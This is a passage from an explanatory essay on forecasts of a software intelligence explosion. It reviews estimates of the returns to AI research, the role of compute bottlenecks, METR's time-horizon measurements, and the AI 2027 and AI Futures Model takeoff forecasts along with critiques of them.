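This matters for how to read the results. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently accounted for half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. If software progress jumped to a new speed and simply stayed there, it would need to be at least six times as fast as before to deliver this in a year. The assumed range of initial speed-ups gives that a 60% chance. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for their other results:

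| Progress compressed | Davidson and Houlden's simulations | Constant speed after the initial jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years into 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years into 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years into 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years into 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the simulations in which progress accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows down or hits the limit, so the headline one-year figures are close to what the guesses about the initial speed-up would give on their own. The value of r matters much more for short bursts of extreme progress.

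The forecast also depends on the starting conditions. In another version, AI takes over research gradually, r starts at a median of 1.7, and the limits are three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of ten years of progress in one year then rises to 32%.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that half of the inputs to one estimate came from asking five lab employees to guess, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Davidson and Houlden describe the work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise taking at most one significant figure seriously. The objection is still fair for the speed-up, because the one-year results depend heavily on it.

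### Counting compute as an input

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill made two sets of estimates of the returns to AI research, one from publications and one from the inputs of a single AI company. The estimates from publications attribute all the progress to people, although the computing power available for experiments was also growing.

The first set of estimates comes from comparing the number of papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models with the growth of efficiency in each field. Chan and colleagues rely on these estimates. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90% range lies entirely above 1, though the ranges for the three fields overlap considerably.

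For the second set, they used data on OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They expressed growth as continuous rates, so a rate of 1.1 means that a quantity triples in a year:

- The efficiency of training language models grew at a rate of 1.1.
- OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85, or about 2.3-fold a year.
- OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a rate of 1.3, or about 3.7-fold a year.

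If staff are the only input, the calculation takes one line:

r = 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.29

This is above the threshold and not far from the computer vision estimate. Now suppose that research needs both people and compute. Ho and Whitfill estimated that a 1% increase in compute raises research input by about 0.67%, which leaves 0.33% for a 1% increase in labour. They took these weights from the way OpenAI divides its research budget. In 2024 it spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes compute's share 59%. A broader calculation, which includes the shares that staff receive and counts only research staff, gives about 75%, and 0.67 is the average. The growth of total research input is then:

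0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Dividing the growth of efficiency by this gives λ/β = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96. That would be the right figure if AI could expand both inputs together. In a software intelligence explosion only labour expands, so doubling the number of researchers raises total research input by just 26%. The growth exponent becomes 1 + 0.33λ − β, and the returns to labour alone are:

r = 0.33 × 0.96 = 0.32

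The estimates of 1.29 and 0.32 are based on the same progress at OpenAI, but the first assumes that people produced all of it, and the last assumes that they produced a third. Ho and Whitfill note that the same correction would bring all their publication-based estimates below 1.

With these growth rates, r would be above 1 only if the weight on compute were below about 0.16. Even if algorithmic progress were faster, with efficiency improving sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues' central estimate), r would be only about 0.5. Reaching 1 would take a more than thirtyfold yearly improvement, which can't be ruled out because their estimates range up to fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which puts the returns from efficiency at 1.07, likewise finds that the rate of algorithmic progress is the largest source of uncertainty.

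Davidson and Houlden also accounted for the fixed supply of compute, but this only lowered their estimate from 4 to 3. They argued that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew as compute grew, so researchers could not run more of these experiments than before. On this view, growth in compute explains little of past progress.

But if experiments must be so large, extra researchers may also be of little use without extra chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that whether labour can readily replace compute depends on whether the model accounts for the scale of frontier experiments.

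The 0.32 figure isn't directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, because it omits their first two adjustments, for more capable AI and for techniques applied after training. Including both would raise it to about 0.93. A person could therefore accept all of OpenAI's growth figures and still estimate r at almost anything from 0.3 to 4, depending on how much they think compute and better AI are worth.

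### What the records miss

Estimates of r depend on which researchers are counted. Counting only papers on language models leaves out work in other fields that improved those models. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses connections that let information skip over layers of the network, an idea that owes much to computer vision. OpenAI's staff figures leave out the university researchers whose ideas the company uses. Since both staff and computing power probably grew more slowly in universities, including universities would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. If all the relevant labour had grown half as fast as OpenAI's staff, the labour-only estimate would be 2.6 instead of 1.29. But Ho and Whitfill point out that ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful, because they don't always work at the scale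 of the largest models.

Rapid progress may also attract researchers, since people join a field when it looks promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate this effect from the effect of research on progress in the chess data, but found none that was convincing.

Erdil and his co-authors reanalyzed data on the US economy. Although the data cover 67 years, research input and productivity rose together so closely (with a correlation of 0.974) that the data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The reanalysis could not reject the possibility that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. If one assumes, on grounds other than these data, that it did have an effect, the data give a fairly precise r of about 0.25.

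Efficiency is also hard to measure, because the amount of compute an algorithm saves can depend on the size of the training run. Growth in hardware also makes new easy discoveries available, because the first researchers with ten times as many chips can find methods that only work at that scale. If the amount of hardware stayed fixed, these easy discoveries would run out.

Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this with a factor of 9/16. This is the ratio of Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition to the sixteen months in Hernandez and Brown's study, which held the level of performance fixed. But the two studies differed in other ways, so scale may explain only part of the gap.

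Most of the figures describe the compute needed to train AI, whereas L = CA requires the compute needed to run it. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold improvement in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. Counting only this effect lowers the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to about 1. Including other ways of reducing the compute needed to run models, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, raises the estimate to between 1 and 2.

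The usual estimates count better training data as better software, and Jones's equation has no separate term for data. If most of the past gains came from better data, a million AI researchers working on algorithms might achieve less than the estimates imply. But they might also be very good at producing data, by checking answers, removing bad examples and writing new problems. The historical record combines the gains from data and algorithms, so we can't use it to tell how large each was.

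Finally, researchers have fitted the equation to gradual change but want to apply it to an intelligence explosion, which could multiply the number of researchers many times over within months. Jones wrote it for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. The equation has no hard limit on how much work people or machines can do in parallel. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises, that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining it could delay an explosion even after AI has taken over research.

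### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing records, and they propose experiments instead. To find out how much progress comes from data, researchers could train models with different combinations of algorithms and training data and compare the results. If most of the improvement came from the data, Ho and Whitfill might consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

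Another experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could try out many ideas in small runs, and a fixed supply of chips would hold them back less. But the final test requires enough computing power for a frontier training run, which only a few organisations have.

The most direct test would be to give researchers different compute budgets at random and measure how much each group improves the software. A measured value would then replace the weight of 0.67, which currently comes from a company's budget and the assumption that markets are competitive. But the experiment would only show the effect of having somewhat more or less compute than usual. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, research labour rises 900-fold while the chips stay the same, and no experiment with human researchers could come close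 to that ratio of labour to chips.

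## Do scarce compute or human-only tasks halt the feedback?

If AI takes over research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than the supply of chips for their experiments. AI may also remain unable to do some of the work. How much either shortage slows the feedback loop depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute assumes a σ of 1, so extra labour always speeds up research, though by less and less. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

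### A ceiling on the pace of research

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson sets out the objection before answering it. Researchers can't tell which ideas will work just by thinking, so they have to run experiments, which need compute. Careful planning gets more out of the same chips, but only up to a point. After that, each advance takes more experiments than the last because ideas get harder to find, and progress slows.

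To put numbers on this, Epoch AI borrowed a σ of about 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who measured how well labour and capital replace each other. Davidson puts such figures into an equation in which labour and compute start out equally important. By that equation, if research labour multiplies while compute stays fixed, software improves at the following multiples of today's pace:

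| Research labour | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

At σ = 0.71, even an unlimited number of researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. That pace wouldn't last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find after research effort stopped growing. Epoch AI concluded that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold, though Davidson couldn't work out where the tenfold figure came from.

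Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. In studies of this kind, the ratio of labour to capital often varies by a factor of only about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten. Most of the studies also cover short periods, and σ tends to be higher over longer ones, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might do this within days or weeks. The studies also vary only the number of workers, not their skill or speed. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one.

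Most of these points make the borrowed estimate of σ less reliable without showing that the true value is higher. Davidson's case for a higher value rests mainly on the ceiling on how much AI researchers could speed up progress. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed it up less than tenfold, and he doubts even a thirtyfold limit. They could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. They could also try several routes to better AI, such as better training data, and only one would have to avoid the bottleneck. From this judgement about the ceiling, he infers that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, though he grants that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

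Davidson says the exact value within this range makes little difference until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. In the table, the two speeds are close when labour has grown tenfold (2.8 and 3.2), but at a thousandfold they are already 10 and 32. His scenario with Houlden begins with 900 times as much research labour, so compute could matter from the start. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

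### Is the scarce input compute or experiments?

One of Davidson's replies would remove the ceiling altogether. If algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as the AI they experiment on stays equally capable. Eth and Davidson made a similar point about past improvements in algorithms in an earlier Forethought report.

Let K be research compute and L the AI labour available at today's efficiency. If software becomes A times as efficient, the effective inputs are AK and AL. In the standard equation, multiplying both inputs by A multiplies research effort by A, whatever σ is. The growth exponent is then p = 1 + λ − β, the same as in a model with no compute constraint.

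The objection still holds if useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Better algorithms would then let a company train more capable models but not run more of these near-frontier experiments.

Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence that researchers can make progress with fewer of them, but it doesn't show that they could still do so if progress became ten or a hundred times as fast.

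Evidence is mixed on how far small experiments and more thought can replace large experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites practitioners who report that many ideas work well in small experiments but scale poorly. It also notes that nobody has publicly established how severely compute limits frontier research.

*TasteVal* (2026) tests the research taste of AI systems, their skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. It scores them by a compute multiplier, which expresses better research as an equivalent amount of extra computing power. The multiplier for Anthropic's Opus 5.0 rose as the model generated more text while working. In one version of the test, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It then often wrote down numerical predictions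 in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, which is the kind of saving Davidson has in mind. But the test covers only a modest increase in thinking, and the gains could run out long before a thousandfold increase.

### What companies' spending implies about σ

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, it will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of that response gives σ:

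ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of compute. If the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, a σ of 2.58 means the company buys six times as much compute per employee and spends three times as much on it.

In their baseline specification, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. Under the equation, this pattern implies that labour and compute replace each other easily.

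The other specification counts near-frontier experiments instead of units of compute. The number of experiments is research compute divided by the compute the company uses for training, so the price of an experiment depends on the size of the training runs. If compute halves in price and training runs grow tenfold, an experiment costs five times as much. Over the period, the cost of experiments rose faster than the cost of staff, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. Firms do this when they can't easily replace an input. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but zero is well within the margin of error. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

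These estimates lead to opposite conclusions because the condition for an explosion changes at σ = 1:

| σ | Software progress explodes if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β, so r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ times the weight on labour is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

If β were negative, even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so they consider an explosion plausible only if σ is at least 1.

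They don't settle which specification is right. The baseline has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correct.

The frontier estimate has its own serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression and cancels out, so the estimate of σ reflects only how staff numbers moved with relative prices after accounting for training compute. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

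Later data show that the assumed ratio is rough. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Everything else, including experiments and synthetic data, therefore cost between three and nine times as much as the final runs. This would affect the estimates of σ only if the ratio changed over time. Denain and Wu's data can't show whether it did, because they cover only one period for each company.

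The baseline estimate of σ isn't stable either. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and another way of calculating the price of compute lowers it to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. The equation can't reach infinity below that threshold, but a σ of 0.89 would still allow research to become about 300 times as fast if labour and compute were equally important at the start.

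### When AI can do only some of the research

Even with plenty of compute, the tasks that AI can't do might hold back the rest. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, models this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects that Jones's equation adds up all research labour into a single number, which allows enough weak researchers to replace any strong one. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and that enough copies of a weak AI could do anything a better AI can.

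In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the output AI produces per unit of compute on them. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips that run the AI researchers stay fixed. The tasks complement each other, with σ below 1, so research runs into two limits:

- Research can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI. If the chips can do nine times as much work as the human staff, research can become at most ten times as fast as with people alone, however many tasks AI can do.
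- Research can't exceed what the human-only tasks allow. With σ at 0.61, the limit is 5.9 times the original pace if AI can do half the tasks and 366 times if it can do 90%, however cheap AI labour becomes.

If only efficiency improves, the human-only tasks determine the pace of progress, which is the Baumol effect. If only capability improves, AI spreads the same computing power over more tasks without adding AI researchers. Efficiency therefore has to supply the new researchers, as population growth does in Jones's account of the economy.

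An explosion therefore requires both limits to rise quickly. Tadepalli calculates how many times each limit doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. He calls these numbers efficiency returns and capability returns, and both must be above 1. AI never takes over every task in this model, but growth can still explode if the human-only share shrinks fast enough.

### How the length of tasks stands in for capability

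Efficiency returns are close to earlier estimates of r. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 2.5-fold a year (a continuous rate of 0.92) and research staff growth at 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing the continuous rates gives a return of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic staff sorted the company's own research and development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only overall shares. Tadepalli instead uses time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. He treats a model as able to do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. If he knows how working hours divide between short and long tasks, he can convert a longer horizon into a larger share of automated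 work.

For this he assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of length cuts the share of work in still longer tasks by the same proportion. He fits the distribution to tasks that METR had timed people doing. The fit has an exponent of 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The capability returns are then:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

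The 1.93 is the growth rate of time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Only 46% of that growth counts, because Tadepalli attributes the rest to growth in training compute, which wouldn't happen in a software intelligence explosion. The 0.39 is 1 − σ, with σ taken from GATE. Before rounding, the result is 3.45.

The Pareto fit is based on very few tasks. Of the 96 tasks with measured times, only 15 took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted every task longer than an hour, the exponent would have been 0.52 and the capability returns would have fallen to about 1.4, still above the threshold.

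The step from test tasks to research is more doubtful. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike much real work. Task length may also be a poor measure of difficulty, since choosing a research direction might take an expert an afternoon and still be harder for an AI than a week of programming.

### Why the odds come out near even

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each of the six inputs at random from a range of plausible values:

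| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The median capability return in the simulations is only 2.01, partly because most of the σ values used are below 0.61. The capability return is still higher than the efficiency return in 80% of the simulations.

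The 49% figure is the share of simulations that meet both conditions, given ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, and he thinks data this noisy can't support a precise probability even if the model is right.

He considers it more useful to know where the uncertainty comes from. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

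The central rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to a rate of 1.17, based on how quickly the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance fell. Rates of 0.99 and 0.92 come from studies of training language models and image-recognition systems. The fourth rate is only 0.09 because it counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. Dropping it and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26. Tadepalli's decision to give the 0.09 rate a sixth of the weight therefore partly determines whether the central estimate is at the threshold or clearly above it.

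His criticism also partly applies to his own model. If an AI gets better at a task it can already do, the model counts this as higher efficiency, so enough mediocre work on a task can still replace excellent work on it. He finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

The larger omission, which works in the other direction, is that compute in this model only runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for training or experiments can't slow them down. Applying Ho and Whitfill's correction for experiment compute to Tadepalli's figures would reduce the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.26. The 49% therefore applies only to whether AI labour could sustain an explosion if experiments didn't limit progress.

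### Measuring the whole loop at once

Another approach is to measure the combined effect of all the bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback as two links, one from better algorithms to more capable AI and one back again. The product of the two links' strengths must exceed β for progress to accelerate by itself. For example, if β is 0.8 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, a 1% gain in capability must speed up algorithmic progress by more than 1.6%.

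Any bottleneck weakens one of the loop's two links. The strength of these links can also change over time, so the loop may be strong enough to cause a burst of acceleration and then become too weak to sustain it.

Cunningham and colleagues' tentative calibration measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research and development by at least 15%. Based on how much engineers report gaining from AI, they estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9% per point and 4 at 15%. Even the 9% may be too high for research as a whole, since engineers can write code faster without getting more compute for their experiments.

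Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but has been getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill add that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. To narrow the uncertainty, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

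## How do benchmark trends become takeoff forecasts?

Forecasts based on effective compute depend on how much of it an AI would need to take over research, which nobody can measure directly. Since 2025, some forecasters have started instead from the tasks AI systems can already do. They extend the trend in the length of those tasks to the point where AI could take over coding, then model how much faster research would go from there. They have far more data on the trend in task length than on how much research would speed up.

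### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the measure that Tadepalli later used as a stand-in for capability. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. The measurement has three steps:

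1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. METR, where the team worked, collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success, P, on a task that takes people a time t:

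P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here h is the time horizon and s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than h, which corresponds to an s of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on about 80% of 24-minute tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks.

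The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The horizon also hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

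The trend was surprisingly regular for such varied tasks. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. On average, it doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### How firm is the trend?

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR picks tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon goes up, but the time between doublings barely changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by adding uncertainty about the human times, which METR had treated as exact. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons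 by 28–47%.

The growth rate could still be biased if more skilled people attempted the longer tasks, because METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks take. The data needed to check this aren't public.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured 14 of the models again. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest.

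A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Frontier models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so part of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from measuring progress by task length.

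By early 2026, models could do most of METR's tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low.

METR then built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Cotra's January prediction was therefore close, though the new tasks make the comparison rough. A horizon of one working month is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. Models would reach it around September 2027 at the new pace, or in mid-2028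 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

A computer can score METR's tasks, and developers can train AI by trial and error on tasks like these, so these figures may overstate how well AI does at other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone forecasting automated research has to assume something about the gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can score and its performance on other work.

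### From longer tasks to a superhuman coder

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over research at a leading company during 2027. The group also published the models behind the scenario's dates. The *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

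The forecast uses two methods. One extends METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon a superhuman coder would need, allowing for AI speeding up its own development. The other estimates when AI will reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, then adds time for each difference between these problems and real work at an AI company.

The second method gave different medians depending on who supplied the inputs. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, got 2028, his colleague Nikola Jurkovic got 2027, and three forecasters at the firm FutureSearch got 2032. After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030.

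The most important choice in the first method was the shape of the trend. With median inputs, the method gave a date of September 2028 if the horizon grew exponentially and January 2027 if it grew superexponentially, meaning that each doubling took a fixed percentage less time than the one before.

One argument for eventual superexponential growth supposes a future AI that is better than people at software tasks of any length. No task would be long enough to bring its success rate down to one half, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to bend upwards at some point. One of the original paper's main authors calls this a good argument in a later note (METR, 2026). But the argument doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the horizon could also jump when somebody invents a new method.

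### An infinity that barely depends on the data

In 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of these models. Its most important objection was that the superexponential version reaches infinity at a date that hardly depends on how capable AI is today.

The reason is a short calculation. If the next doubling takes T months and each later doubling takes a fraction d less time than the one before, all the remaining doublings together take T/d months. The current horizon doesn't appear in this formula. With T at five months and d at 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. The starting point does affect when AI reaches a finite target, but much less than it would with exponential growth:

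| Current horizon | Months to a one-month horizon, exponential | Months to a one-month horizon, superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 27 |
| 1 second | 96 | 43 |

Overstating the horizon 3,600-fold would therefore move the superexponential date by only 16 months. That date depends mainly on the current doubling time, which METR measures, and on d, which the forecasters had to guess. Reducing d from 10% to 5% moves the point where the horizon becomes infinite from 50 months away to 100.

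One can try to estimate d, the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, from the record. Going from GPT-2's two seconds to 27 hours takes about 15.6 doublings, and AI did it in a little under eight years. If d were 10% and the next doubling were due to take 3.6 months, the climb would have taken twelve and a half years. A d of about 5.5% fits much better, and the trend would then reach infinity in 2032. But two exponentials with constant doubling times, a slower one until about 2023 and a faster one since, would also fit, and they never reach infinity.

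The doublings may have begun to shorten only recently, as a defender of the 10% figure could argue, but then the earlier record can't be used to estimate d. METR reports that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025, which was all the data available to *AI 2027*, much better than a hyperbola did.

titotal also found that a graph the authors had posted on social media did not match their model. They agreed that the curve wasn't representative of the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, apologised and promised to fix this in future.

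They also accepted some of the other criticisms. They dropped an argument for superexponential growth that relied on the difference between companies' public and internal models. They agreed that the forecast for RE-Bench was inconsistent with the forecast for time horizons, and thought that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. But they defended fitting a curve to the RE-Bench scores. Although the fit required guessing the highest possible score, they thought it was still better than no fit.

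These concessions did not resolve the main disagreement. The authors still thought the horizon would eventually become infinite, and titotal had shown that much of the forecast came from this assumption, not from METR's data as readers might have thought.

### Years of research in a few months

*AI 2027* stops using benchmark trends after the superhuman coder. Its *Takeoff Forecast* divides the rest of the path into milestones. For each stage, it estimates how long people would need to complete it without AI, and how many times faster AI would make algorithmic progress.

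| Milestone | Progress speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 2.3–380 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2.4–1,000,000 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The first milestone in the table is an AI that can do all of a company's AI research. The second is an AI vastly better at AI research than the best person, and the third is an AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

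The forecast assumes that the speed-up rises during each stage. If it rises smoothly from 25 to 250, 19 years of human research takes about three and a half months. That is close to the roughly four months between the two researcher milestones, which the forecast puts in July and November 2027 if a superhuman coder arrives in March. The median date for superintelligence is April 2028, though the 80% interval extends beyond 2100.

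The arithmetic is simple, but both the 19 years and the speed-ups are judgements, because there is no record of a superhuman researcher becoming a superintelligent one. An interval that extends to a million years is an honest way to express such uncertainty, but when the interval is that wide, the exact month of a simulation's median has little meaning.

The authors also had to assume how quickly research gets harder. They worked backwards from their estimate for the first stage, between the coder and the researcher, and got returns to software research (r) of 1.56 to 2.77 in different parts of the model. At these values, each doubling of the speed-up takes 22–36% less time than the one before. The values are above the central estimates that Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill, calculated from records of research.

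### Three stages in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single model, the AI Futures Model. Its authors say that only some of its 33 parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The model follows one leading AI company through three stages.

The first stage, coding, ends with the automated coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. Like *AI 2027*, the model starts from METR's trend and a guess at the horizon such an AI would need. The forecast depends heavily on this guess. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month might be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Getting from one month to 100 years takes about ten doublings, which would take three years at the pace of November 2026 and six years at the original pace.

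The model then converts horizons into effective compute. This lets the trend slow down if a company can no longer expand its computing power as quickly, or speed up as AI does more of the work. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The model treats these tasks as poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one third.

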